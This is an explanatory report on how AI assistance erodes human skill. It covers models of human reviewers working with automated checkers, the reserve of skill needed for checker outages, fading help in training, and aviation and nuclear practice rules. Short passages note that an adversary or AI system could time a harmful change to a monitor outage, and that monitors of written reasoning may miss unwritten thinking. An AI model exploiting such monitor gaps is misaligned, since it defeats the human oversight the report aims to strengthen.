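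In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) work out when a firm gains by letting human skill disappear entirely. In their model, a manager decides what share of a worker's tasks to hand to an AI. The worker's skill grows with the tasks she does herself and fades with those she hands over, so someone who hands over half her work ends up with half the skill she could have had. In the simplest version, the tool adds as much to a novice's output as to a veteran's. If the manager hands over everything, skill falls to zero and output settles at α − γ, where α is the value of the tool's own work and γ is the loss from using it on tasks that suit it less well. The firm gains in the long run if that exceeds what a fully skilled worker would produce alone. For example, if she would produce 1 and γ is also 1, a tool with an α of 3 doubles the firm's output to 2, even with no human skill left.

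A weaker tool can reduce output in the long run. With an α of 1 and the rates of learning and discounting that Caosun and Aral use as an illustration, the manager's best choice is to hand over an eighth of the work to the AI. Output rises by 11% at first, then falls as skill fades, and settles about 1.6% below where it began. A manager who foresees this will still choose it, because the gains come early and the losses late. The "trap" of the paper's title arises when the manager cares less about the distant future than the worker does, or ignores what the worker's skill is worth elsewhere. The worker then ends up worse off than if the AI had never arrived. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, but only if people forget fast enough.

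On this reasoning, the case for letting human skill decline gets stronger as AI improves. But in Caosun and Aral's model, the tool never breaks down and nobody has to do the work without it.

### How a person and a checker add up

Gan and Gan accept that a better checker can reduce the total cost of errors and of preventing them, then ask what happens when it stops working. Their model uses the sensitivity index d′, which measures how well someone tells errors from correct work:

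d′² = B + K + G

B is the evidence that people could use without specialist training, K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which is zero when the checker isn't working. The squares add because the model assumes that the sources of evidence are independent. Doubling d′ takes four times as much evidence, just as it takes four equally good independent measurements to make an estimate twice as precise.

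Suppose B is 0.25 and K is 2.46. Without the checker, d′ is √2.71, about 1.645, and reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 50% of the errors. A checker that adds 6.25 raises the total to 8.96 and d′ to 2.993. At the same false-alarm rate, the reviewers and the checker together catch 91.1% of the errors. People with only the baseline evidence and no checker would catch about 13%.

These figures and the simulation results below are illustrations. They use parameters that Gan and Gan chose rather than estimated from any workplace.

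### Why a better checker makes practice less worthwhile

Skill is worth less to an organisation when few errors are left to catch. In the example, one more unit of skill raises detection by 11 percentage points without a checker. With the checker worth 6.25, the same unit adds about 2 points. With a checker worth 16, it adds about a tenth of a point, because people and the checker together were already catching more than 99% of the errors.

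Practice and training cost the same as before, however. An organisation that wants to minimise the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors will stop investing in skill when more training or practice would cost more than the errors it would prevent. It reaches that point sooner with a better checker.

The managers in the model know that skill fades, and in the main simulation they bear the full cost of every missed error. At the accounting firm, by contrast, managers had not noticed that their staff had forgotten how to handle fixed assets. Gan and Gan show that well-informed managers with good incentives could end up with similarly unpractised staff.

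### What happens when the checker fails

The simulation compares three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each has had a working checker for a long time and then loses it.

| Checker's contribution (G) | Routine practice kept | Human skill (K) | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught, start of outage | Errors caught, ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
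| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker has given up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 13% that untrained people would catch. Their skills then recover quickly, partly because the simulation lets new practice and training take effect in the next period.

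Even so, the organisation with the best checker misses the fewest errors overall in the simulation. Over a long history in which the checker is out of action 20% of the time, it misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It misses more during outages (41.3% against 23.0%) but almost none the rest of the time. If only the total number of missed errors matters, the best checker is the right choice despite the loss of skill.

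That conclusion assumes that errors are no more common during outages than at other times. Going by the averages, the best checker would lose its advantage if errors were about 2.7 times as common during outages and the organisations had not planned for this. This could easily happen, for instance when a change to a program introduces faults and also leaves the checker unable to analyse the code. Someone who wanted to get a harmful change past the checks would also wait for the start of an outage, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors. Gan and Gan do not model an opponent, or an AI system, that chooses when to act.

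The simulated checker also catches about 99% of errors, even with untrained staff. Today's automated monitors of AI systems are not dependable enough to justify the same confidence. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Would employers keep a reserve anyway?

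Firms have their own reason to preserve skill, since they need someone to do the work when the AI fails. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm decides how much to involve its workers now, knowing that this affects how well they can stand in later. If its workers cannot leave, the firm invests less in their skill when the AI fails less often. The quality of the AI's work when it doesn't fail has no effect on this investment, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI fails.

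In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a checker that does better work while it is running does reduce investment in skill, because the reviewer's skill adds less alongside it. Which model fits depends on the job. A remote specialist who helps a driverless car when it meets an ambiguous road is mostly a stand-in, as in Singh's model. A programmer who reviews code after an AI has reviewed it is supposed to find what the AI missed, which fits Gan and Gan's model better. But if she merely endorses the AI's list, as many developers in Tufano's experiment nearly did, her skill adds little until the AI is unavailable, and she is closer to a stand-in too.

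More reliable AI also gives people less practice, because they practise when it fails. Singh and colleagues calculate how involved a worker must be to maintain her skill. With the learning and forgetting rates in their examples, she must be 57% involved if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% involved if it fails 5% of the time. Bainbridge made the same point about process plants.

Competition for staff changes which workers a firm invests in. A firm that only wants a fallback involves its weakest workers most, since they have the most to learn and the firm can bring them up to a usable standard cheaply. If workers can move and pay is much the same everywhere, firms may attract them by offering jobs that build skill. That favours stronger workers, who are almost as good as the AI and for whom extra skill is worth more. But a rival can benefit from people it did not train. In one of the paper's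 examples, two identical firms end up with opposite policies, and the one that builds no skill earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47). A good labour market therefore does not guarantee that anyone maintains a reserve of skilled workers.

Firms also invest less in skill when other people suffer from the errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and at the start of an outage it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making firms liable would strengthen their incentive, but customers and insurers may be unable to see which firms have kept their skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), which also uses a theoretical model, finds that more insurance for AI liability does not make those firms any easier to identify unless insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI.

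### How large a reserve is enough?

If an organisation waits until the checker fails to retrain its staff, errors will keep arriving before the training helps. Gan and Gan derive how much skill the organisation needs at the outset. Let K* be the skill required to meet the detection target without the checker, q the share of skill that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training starts to help.

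At the start of the outage the organisation has K. One period later it has qK, then q²K, and so on. Training that began when the checker failed first helps after L periods, so the existing skill has to cover the decision at the start and the L − 1 that follow. It is lowest at the last of these, when q^(L−1) × K remains. That has to be at least K*, so

K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

If people lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 units. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill will fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. With this decline, the reviewers in the earlier example, who had just enough skill to catch half the errors, would catch about 41% by the fourth decision.

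People who get no practice at all could plausibly lose 10% of their skill a month. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, which is roughly that rate, although they studied physical procedures and measured skill in different units. At that rate, with monthly periods, a training lag of two years would require a starting reserve about 11 times the target level. No organisation is likely to hold that much, so where training is slow, people have to keep practising or the organisation needs some other protection.

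The rule gives a smaller answer if trained people are already due to arrive, if the outage is short, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people's skills up. Experienced people often regain some skill by checking by hand, so the rule is cautious for them.

Average uptime is a poor guide to how much human skill a manager should keep in reserve. Two checkers can each be down 20% of the time, one through scattered short outages and the other through rare long ones. In the model, long outages make skill less valuable while the checker is working and much more valuable once it has failed. Managers who only minimise cost will then rebuild most of the skill after the outage has started, which is too late for the first decisions.

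### Setting a minimum

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives little weight to a rare outage of the automated checker. A minimum standard instead requires staff to catch a certain share of errors during any outage, however unlikely one is. An organisation can set this standard without estimating how often the checker will fail, and few have enough experience to make that estimate.

Maintaining a minimum level of human skill does not necessarily cost much. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of being able to catch at least half of the errors at any time without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this adds nothing, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807, which is still a third below the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker. In this example, an organisation can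 therefore adopt the best checker and use part of the saving to keep its people competent through practice.

Stricter targets require much more skill. To catch 90% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate, people need a d′ of 2.926, or 8.31 units of skill above the baseline. That is more than three times what the middle organisation keeps. Some plans for controlling AI systems have people audit the outputs that a trusted AI model selects, and assume that an audit always exposes an attempted attack. If the monitoring is down and people must catch 99% of these attempts on their own, they need 15.5 units.

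### Protection without more skill

Human skill is only one way to get through an outage. A second automated checker can take over if the first fails, as long as the same event does not disable both. The second checker also needs its own sources of information, because two checkers that use the same mistaken reference document will miss the same errors.

A software team may also need no reserve if it can postpone a change until the checker is back or suspend the affected service. A hospital has less freedom to delay when a patient is already on the operating table.

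Reviewers can also flag more of the work. At the start of the outage, the organisation with the best checker catches 21.5% of errors if it accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% if it accepts 20%, but at the higher rate four times as much sound work needs a second look. For a 90% target, accepting the higher rate reduces the skill required from 8.31 units to 4.26. Flagging more work only helps if the flagged work can wait or if somebody else is competent to examine it.

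### Measuring the reserve

An organisation can estimate most of the quantities in the model by testing its own staff. Gan and Gan suggest giving reviewers new cases whose correct answers are known, including planted errors where real ones are too rare, and counting false alarms as well as hits. The reviewers' squared d′ without the checker gives B + K. Giving the same test to people without the specialist training provides an estimate of B. Retesting the reviewers with the checker on shows how much it helps them.

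Regularly testing the automated checker alone on current work can reveal failures that nobody has reported. If its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes errors from correct work, falls, the checker is probably no longer suited to the kind of work it now receives, and the human reserve may already be needed.

The organisation repeats the test to estimate how fast skill fades. If people have had little practice or training between tests, dividing the later score by the earlier one gives the share of skill they kept. If they have practised, a regression using the earlier score and records of the practice they actually did can separate the skill they kept from the skill that practice added. Random error in the earlier score would make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test into halves and using the score on one half to adjust for random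 error in the other.

These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the standard error of the squared d′ is about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer at 2.71 from one at 8.56, the level a 90% target requires, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that the middle organisation's staff would suffer in one period without practice. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that loss would take more than 70 reviewers, each tested twice on 200 items. A small team can therefore find out whether it is far below its target, but will struggle to measure how fast it is getting worse. Increasing the number of sound items from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16, because reviewers wrongly flag so few sound items that 100 give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

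### When a better checker does not weaken the reserve

The main result depends on the checker substituting for skill. Some tools make skill more valuable, for instance by turning up clues that only an expert can interpret. Caosun and Aral's model also allows for this, and higher-skilled workers then gain more from the AI. If an organisation's test results show that the checker adds more to squared d′ for people who do well unaided, it is making their skill more useful, and a better checker might give managers a reason to invest in more skill.

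Very strict limits on false alarms can also reverse the result. When reviewers are allowed to flag almost nothing and have little evidence, a little more evidence makes further evidence more useful. Gan and Gan prove that this cannot happen if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%, or if the checker catches at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence. The exception is therefore limited to weak checkers and doesn't apply to the argument for letting human skill decline, which is about strong ones.

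Skill may also fade less than Gan and Gan assume in their model. The Japanese doctors who alternated between working with and without AI for three years got no worse at finding adenomas unaided. Gan and Gan accept that relying on the checker need not weaken the reserve if skill stays stable despite less practice, or if modest training maintains it. No study has yet tested their central prediction by giving similar teams better and worse checkers and tracking how well the teams detect errors unaided over time.

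The model assumes that people make full use of both their own evidence and a working checker's, but the radiologists who followed wrong advice did not. If skilled people defer to the checker, the simulation overstates how many errors they catch while the checker is running. It also overstates the value of their skill on an ordinary day, so managers would have even less reason to pay for practice.

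The reserve rule holds regardless of most of this, because it is calculated from how much skill an organisation needs and how fast it loses that skill, whatever the cause. But the rule covers only the kinds of error the organisation chose to test for. A team skilled enough to catch every planted fault on its list can still miss an unfamiliar one.

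## Does withdrawing help gradually preserve skill?

Teachers often withdraw help gradually, so that learners do a little more of the work themselves each time. Psychologists call this *fading*. It has a fairly good record with beginners learning a set procedure. It could also be used to train overseers, who must be able to find errors when the AI is wrong or unavailable, but keeping an expert's skill from declining is a different task from teaching a beginner.

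### Ways to reduce help

An instructor can reduce help on a timetable or let it depend on what the learner does.

| Schedule | When the learner gets help | Example: a programmer learning to review code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decline | Often at first, then less often on a set timetable | The AI comments on every change in the first week, every second change in the next week and every fourth after that |
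| Error threshold | Only after an error larger than a set limit | The AI comments only if she misses a serious fault |
| Summary | After a set number of attempts | She gets one report after every ten reviews |
| On request | Whenever the learner asks | She opens the AI's comments when she is stuck |
| Adaptive | More after failures, less after successes | The AI stops pointing out a type of fault once she has found it herself several times |

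*Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) describes a golf-putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen that compared four rules for giving feedback over 100 putts. One group got feedback on every putt, and another only when a putt missed the target distance by more than 10%. For a third group, the tolerance grew from 0 to 20%, so feedback faded, and for a fourth it shrank from 20% to 5%. The group that got feedback on every putt did best during practice, but the group with the constant 10% threshold did best afterwards, both immediately and on a later test.

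When feedback comes only for errors above a threshold, a learner can take silence to mean that the putt was good enough. This works only if whoever gives the feedback reliably notices errors. An AI reviewer that makes no comment may have missed a fault, and a programmer who takes its silence as approval is showing automation bias.

Marschall and colleagues also combined the results of 40 studies that compared feedback after every attempt with reduced feedback. During practice, people who got feedback every time were ahead by 0.21 standard deviations. A day or more later, people who had received reduced feedback were ahead by 0.22. These averages probably make reduced feedback look better than it is. Two or three more studies with no effect would have brought either figure below 0.2, and another 19 studies with delayed tests did not support the predicted benefit of reduced feedback but reported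 too few statistics to include. Sport tasks showed no consistent pattern. McKay and colleagues' larger meta-analysis later found no reliable reversal between practice and delayed tests either.

The analysis does not establish which schedule is best. It pooled fading with fixed, random and learner-chosen reductions in feedback, so it has no separate figure for fading. Together these reductions had an advantage of 0.30 on delayed tests, compared with 0.14 for thresholds and summaries, but results within both groups varied too much to rank the two. In McKay's own putting experiment, people whose feedback faded did about as well the next day as people who got feedback after every putt.

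Marschall and colleagues suggest that feedback becomes part of the task, so the task changes slightly for people who have always had feedback when it stops. People on a reduced feedback schedule have already practised without it. If this is right, fading may mainly make it easier to adjust when help stops, which would still be valuable to an overseer whose AI checker fails without warning.

When help is given on request, learners decide when to get it, and they may judge this badly. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. But learners can get better at asking for help. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues report that students in their classroom study began to use a computer tutor's help more deliberately when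 they received feedback on how they used it.

### Removing one step at a time

Checking contracts or code depends more on reasoning than on movement. Most tests of fading on reasoning tasks use *worked examples*, which are problems with every step of the solution written out. The learner studies a complete example, then fills in one missing step in a similar problem, then two in the next, and so on until she solves a whole problem alone.

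*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) compared fading, in which help is withdrawn gradually, with a more abrupt method, in which learners study a complete example, solve a whole problem alone, then repeat. Both groups solved half of the steps themselves and saw the correct solutions. In the first experiment, two ninth-grade classes in Germany calculated the cost of running electrical devices. Two days later, the 20 pupils taught with fading scored 79% on similar problems, compared with 62% for the 15 in the other class. One of the researchers taught both classes and expected one method to work better. The second experiment avoided that weakness by randomly assigning 54 psychology students to two versions of a computer lesson on probability. On a test in the same session, the fading group scored 54% on similar problems and the other group 44%.

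Neither experiment found a reliable benefit from fading on problems that needed a different method. In the first, the fading group scored 36% and the comparison group 21%, but with so few pupils that difference could easily be due to chance. In the second, the fading group scored 39% and the comparison group 43%.

Fading seems to have worked by reducing learners' errors. In the probability lesson, students in the fading group got 66% of their practice steps right, compared with 52% in the other group, and this difference statistically accounted for almost all of their later advantage. Shen and Tamkin gave a seemingly opposite explanation for why programmers learned more without AI, which was that they ran into more errors. The two explanations can both hold because people learn from an error only if they can work out what caused it. An experienced programmer can often do that with a new library,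 but a student who has seen only one probability problem often can't.

Renkl and colleagues suggest that avoiding errors helps people learn a familiar procedure but does not make them think about the principles behind it. This makes fading less useful as preparation for oversight, because many of the errors an overseer has to catch will be unfamiliar. In *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003), Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill tried to address this by combining fading with prompts that asked learners to identify the principle behind each worked step.

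### Following the learner's progress

A fixed schedule withdraws help whether or not the learner is keeping up. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006), in *Comparing Static Fading with Adaptive Fading to Independent Problem Solving*, tested an alternative with 65 pupils aged 13 to 16, who learned to calculate the total resistance of an electrical circuit. One problem concerned two speakers, of 16 and 8 ohms, wired in parallel to a 6-volt battery. The solution has three steps:

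1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to find the currents: 6/16 = 0.375 amps and 6/8 = 0.75 amps.
2. Add the currents: 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current: 6/1.125 = about 5.3 ohms.

Each pupil worked through up to eight such problems. The computer assigned more steps either on a fixed schedule or after the pupil solved the current ones correctly. The last column shows one possible path through the adaptive version.

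| Problem | Steps the pupil solves, fixed schedule | Steps the pupil solves, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | Step 3 (correct) |
| 3 | Step 3 | Steps 2 and 3 (step 2 wrong) |
| 4 | Step 3 | Step 3 (correct) |
| 5 | Steps 2 and 3 | Steps 2 and 3 (correct) |
| 6 | Steps 2 and 3 | All three (correct) |
| 7 | All three | All three |
| 8 | All three | All three |

This pupil gets step 2 wrong on the third problem, so the fourth problem shows her that step again before she retries it on the fifth. A pupil who makes the same mistake on the fixed schedule moves on to the next problem as planned.

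Pupils on the adaptive schedule scored an average of 95 out of 100 on problems like those they had practised, compared with 87 for those on the fixed schedule, despite practising for about two minutes less. The gain came from pupils with lower school grades, who averaged 95 with the adaptive schedule and 77 with the fixed one. Most pupils in both groups still struggled with problems that required the same principles in a different order, averaging 20 with the adaptive schedule and 7 with the fixed one. Pupils took the test straight after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage lasted.

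There is some evidence that withdrawing help gradually can preserve skill for a week. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Salden and others in which 57 German pupils learned geometry from a computer tutor. One group solved every step themselves. The other two groups were shown worked steps that the tutor gradually removed, on a fixed schedule for one group and as each pupil improved for the other. A week later, the group whose help was adapted to each pupil scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than the other two groups taken together. That comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to the pupil, because one of the other groups never saw any worked steps.

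The adaptive version of the tutor used pupils' explanations to decide when to remove worked steps, because at first the worked steps already gave the answers. For instance, the tutor might show that an angle is 30 degrees, and the pupil would have to give the reason, that it is complementary to a 60-degree angle (the two add up to 90). When Otieno and colleagues reanalysed the data, pupils who had given more wrong reasons did clearly worse on unfamiliar problems a week later (a correlation of −0.49), whereas the share of wrong answers barely predicted how well pupils did on those problems (−0.12).

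An AI system that reduced its help each time a programmer correctly approved a change could withdraw it too early, because she may be approving sound code without knowing why it is sound. Asking her to explain her approvals would be a better test of whether she is ready to work alone.

### When help gets in the way

Help that beginners need can hold back people who know more, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) taught circuit analysis to 185 engineering students. Students who knew little beforehand learned most by studying an example and then solving a similar problem, while those who knew more learned most by trying the problem before seeing the example. Gradually withdrawing help (fading) was no better overall than either order, although the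 researchers had expected it to be. They also describe a study of trade apprentices by Kalyuga and others, in which examples worked better than practice problems at first but lost their advantage as the apprentices gained experience.

Beginners have little attention to spare for working things out alone, as they do when learning complex movements. People who already know a method learn little from reading it again, and they miss a chance to practice it.

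The *assistance dilemma* is Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven's name for the wider problem of how much help to give. LearnLab, a centre for research on learning, says on its web page *Assistance dilemma* that people given too little help may flounder and waste time, while those given too much may disengage or form no lasting memory. Withdrawing help gradually does not remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to decide when the learner is ready for less.

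### Experiments with AI help

Most recent experiments with AI change the form of the help instead of gradually withdrawing it. Hints seem safer than answers, judging by Bastani's guided tutor and the people in Liu's experiment who asked for hints. But a tool can keep giving hints for years without reducing them, so these results don't show whether withdrawing help gradually preserves skill.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had a guided language model, an unrestricted one or none. The guided group did no better during practice. On one later quiz without help, it scored 23 points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than the unrestricted group (−0.4 to 33). That quiz had the widest gap, so these figures probably overstate the benefit. On the final exam, the guided group scored about 14 points higher than both other groups,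 but neither difference was statistically significant. Judging by these figures, each group seems to have had only about a dozen students, too few for a firm conclusion.

A less encouraging result comes from checking whether claims are true, a task much closer to oversight. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study that compared an AI that gave its verdict immediately with one that first showed the evidence and asked for the person's own judgement. When people were tested without AI about eight days later, the study detected no advantage for showing the evidence first. The estimate was too uncertain to establish that the two designs are equally good, but the result is a reason not to assume that every tool that makes people think first will leave them more capable.

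Trattner proposes a larger trial with two more groups, one that practises checking claims without AI and one that does something unrelated. Both are necessary because people who use AI might learn more than the unrelated-task group but less than people who practise without AI. An organisation that replaces practice with AI needs to know how much its staff would have learned from the practice.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) also tested help on request, this time with AI, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They gave people logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. People chose whether to ask, so these differences may have arisen because weaker solvers asked more. But the experiment does show that a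 small cost can reduce how much people rely on AI without banning it.

Help can also begin only after a learner makes an error. In a trial at five British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an online platform offered tutoring when a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong. The tutor was either a person or an AI whose messages a person checked before they were sent. Both groups got tutoring only after an error, so the trial did not test whether waiting for an error is better than helping from the start.

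Few of these experiments tested people without help after a delay. A convincing experiment on fading would start two groups with the same AI help, reduce it for one group as people improve, keep it constant for the other, and test both groups without help weeks later.

### An overseer's AI does not go away

Teachers withdraw worked examples so that pupils learn to solve problems alone, whereas an overseer keeps her AI because the aim is for the two of them to catch more errors together. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) notes that even in education it is hard to tell when to withdraw generative AI, because it adapts to the student with every exchange. The paper suggests focusing less on removing support and more on teaching students to manage their own use of AI.

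Tsim and colleagues distinguish two paths for doctors in training. On the first, a human expert gradually withdraws help as the trainee becomes independent. On the second, the AI's support is permanent, and the trainee shows her growing independence by deciding when and how to use it. They argue that doctors need both, but they offer no data. The second path also gives a doctor no practice at finding what the AI misses unless she sometimes works without it.

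Overseers would therefore have to alternate between aided and unaided work indefinitely. Their schedule would vary the time between unaided sessions instead of the number of worked steps. LearnLab also counts this as fading, because longer gaps between practice sessions make remembering harder.

Suppose an overseer loses 10% of her remaining skill for each month without practice, roughly the rate that Tatel and Ackerman's estimates imply, and one unaided session restores her full skill. With monthly sessions, her skill never falls below 90% of its full level. With sessions every three months it falls to 73%, and with sessions every six months to 53%. Both assumptions are crude, since one session may not restore everything and an overseer who reads the AI's work closely may lose less. Instead of fixing the interval between sessions, an organisation could lengthen it after she does well on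 an unaided test and shorten it after she does badly.

Alternating between working with and without AI does not by itself guarantee that people keep their skill. Unaided detection fell among the Polish doctors who alternated, but not among the Japanese doctors who did. Neither hospital system arranged the alternation to maintain skill. Doctors also seldom find out when they miss a polyp while working without AI, so they get practice without correction.

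The worked-example experiments studied how pupils and students learn a new procedure, not how people maintain a skill, and the longest delay before a test was a week. They suggest that a trainee radiologist might learn well if an AI first explained every finding on a scan, then left her to complete more and more of the reading. That could help prevent never-skilling. But the worked steps were always correct and participants were tested on producing solutions, so the experiments did not measure whether fading helps anyone notice a fault in someone else's work.

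An experienced radiologist can already read scans, but she risks losing that skill through lack of practice. The expertise reversal effect suggests that explanations at the start would do little for her and that she should read the scan before seeing the AI's findings. If her skill has already lapsed, she may be closer to a beginner and, like the accountants who had to relearn fixed-asset accounting, might benefit from a gradual return to working alone.

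### Why people may reject help that holds back answers

Many people ask AI for the answer when given a choice, as most of the AI users did in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, some people used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. If a company gives its staff a tool that only offers hints, they may paste their work into a different tool.

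Such a tool slows a person down today, and any benefit comes later, if she needs the skill. The pupils who used Bastani's chatbot did not think they had learned less, so she may not notice what she loses by taking answers. Her employer may also want the work finished, and a patient or client would usually prefer the most accurate result now.

People may also reject a schedule because it does not suit them. In the circuit experiment with fixed and adaptive fading, pupils rated from 1 to 5 how useful they found the way the program chose steps for them. On the fixed schedule, pupils with higher grades gave it 4.3 and those with lower grades gave it 3.4. There was no such gap on the adaptive schedule. An expert who complains that an AI's hints waste her time may be right, because she already knows the method they lead to.

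Requiring people to do some checking can also change how much they trust the AI. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a misleading assistant less when its design involved them in verifying its claims. Lower trust is appropriate for a misleading assistant, but a company selling a good one might worry that the same design would reduce trust in its product.

An AI reviewer that waits until a programmer has recorded her own findings should be easier for her to accept than one that only gives hints, because she still gets its full list a few minutes later. Trying the problem before seeing the solution also suited the more advanced engineering students. But she has to take the time to review the code properly first, and a team that adopted AI to save that time may not be willing to spend it on every change.

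## Which workplace measures keep overseers competent?

Employers have to choose measures according to why their staff miss errors, because lost skill and deference to the AI need different remedies. Nuclear plants, airlines and airports have used several such measures for years, though the evidence that they work is uneven.

### Required practice

The federal rule *Conditions of licenses*, published in the eCFR, requires power reactor operators in the United States to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep running the controls. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

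Ordinary shifts rarely include an emergency, so a separate rule covers training. The standard programme in eCFR lists 27 operations and faults. Nuclear plant operators must practise 12 every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. Those 15 include a fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can practise on a simulator if it closely reproduces their plant. They also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years.

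The shifts keep operators familiar with how the plant normally behaves, and the drills let them practice skills that normal operation seldom requires. Neither does much to keep operators from trusting the instruments too readily.

Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Comparing Currency* describes requalifying in the simulator as routine, so the rule does not seem burdensome. But it does not require pilots to switch off the autopilot, and a pilot could meet it with a few minutes of hand flying.

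The best support for these rules is Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, in which recent practice predicted hand-flying skill better than total experience did. The finding supports requiring regular practice, but it does not show that three landings or seven shifts is the right amount. An employer that has measured how fast its own staff lose skill could calculate how much practice they need to keep an adequate reserve of skill.

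### When practice is only encouraged

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged, but did not require, airlines to let pilots practise manual flying in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to check this. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and found that only two had examined how much their own pilots used the autopilot.

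Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

The rules let pilots use some automation during their evaluations, so the results did not show how well they flew without it. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most of his colleagues turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of making a mistake while being graded.

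The auditors also examined how airlines taught pilots to monitor the aircraft and each other, a task closer to overseeing an AI. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the phrases pilots call out to each other. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected basing training on such measurements.

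Airlines must now include some hand-flown exercises in training, such as a full departure and arrival. On ordinary flights, the FAA still encourages hand flying rather than requiring it, and it repeated that encouragement in 2017 (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that pilots sometimes fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, but advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard test exercises so well that the results may not reflect their underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones, such as an approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

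European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommends manual practice but does not require it, and asks airlines to monitor flight data to see whether practice makes flying less precise. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) reports that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

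A company that encourages its staff to do some work without AI could end up as poorly informed as the FAA was. It can more easily check whether they do, though, because most AI tools can record when people use them.

### Planted errors

Airport staff who inspect X-ray images of luggage hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into the images of real bags. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the software immediately shows whether she caught or missed a planted threat. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes this as a regulated part of cabin-baggage screening in Britain, where the company has supported the system for more than 20 years. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that airports also use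 the recorded decisions to estimate how many threats their screeners detect.

Planting threats makes them more common, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

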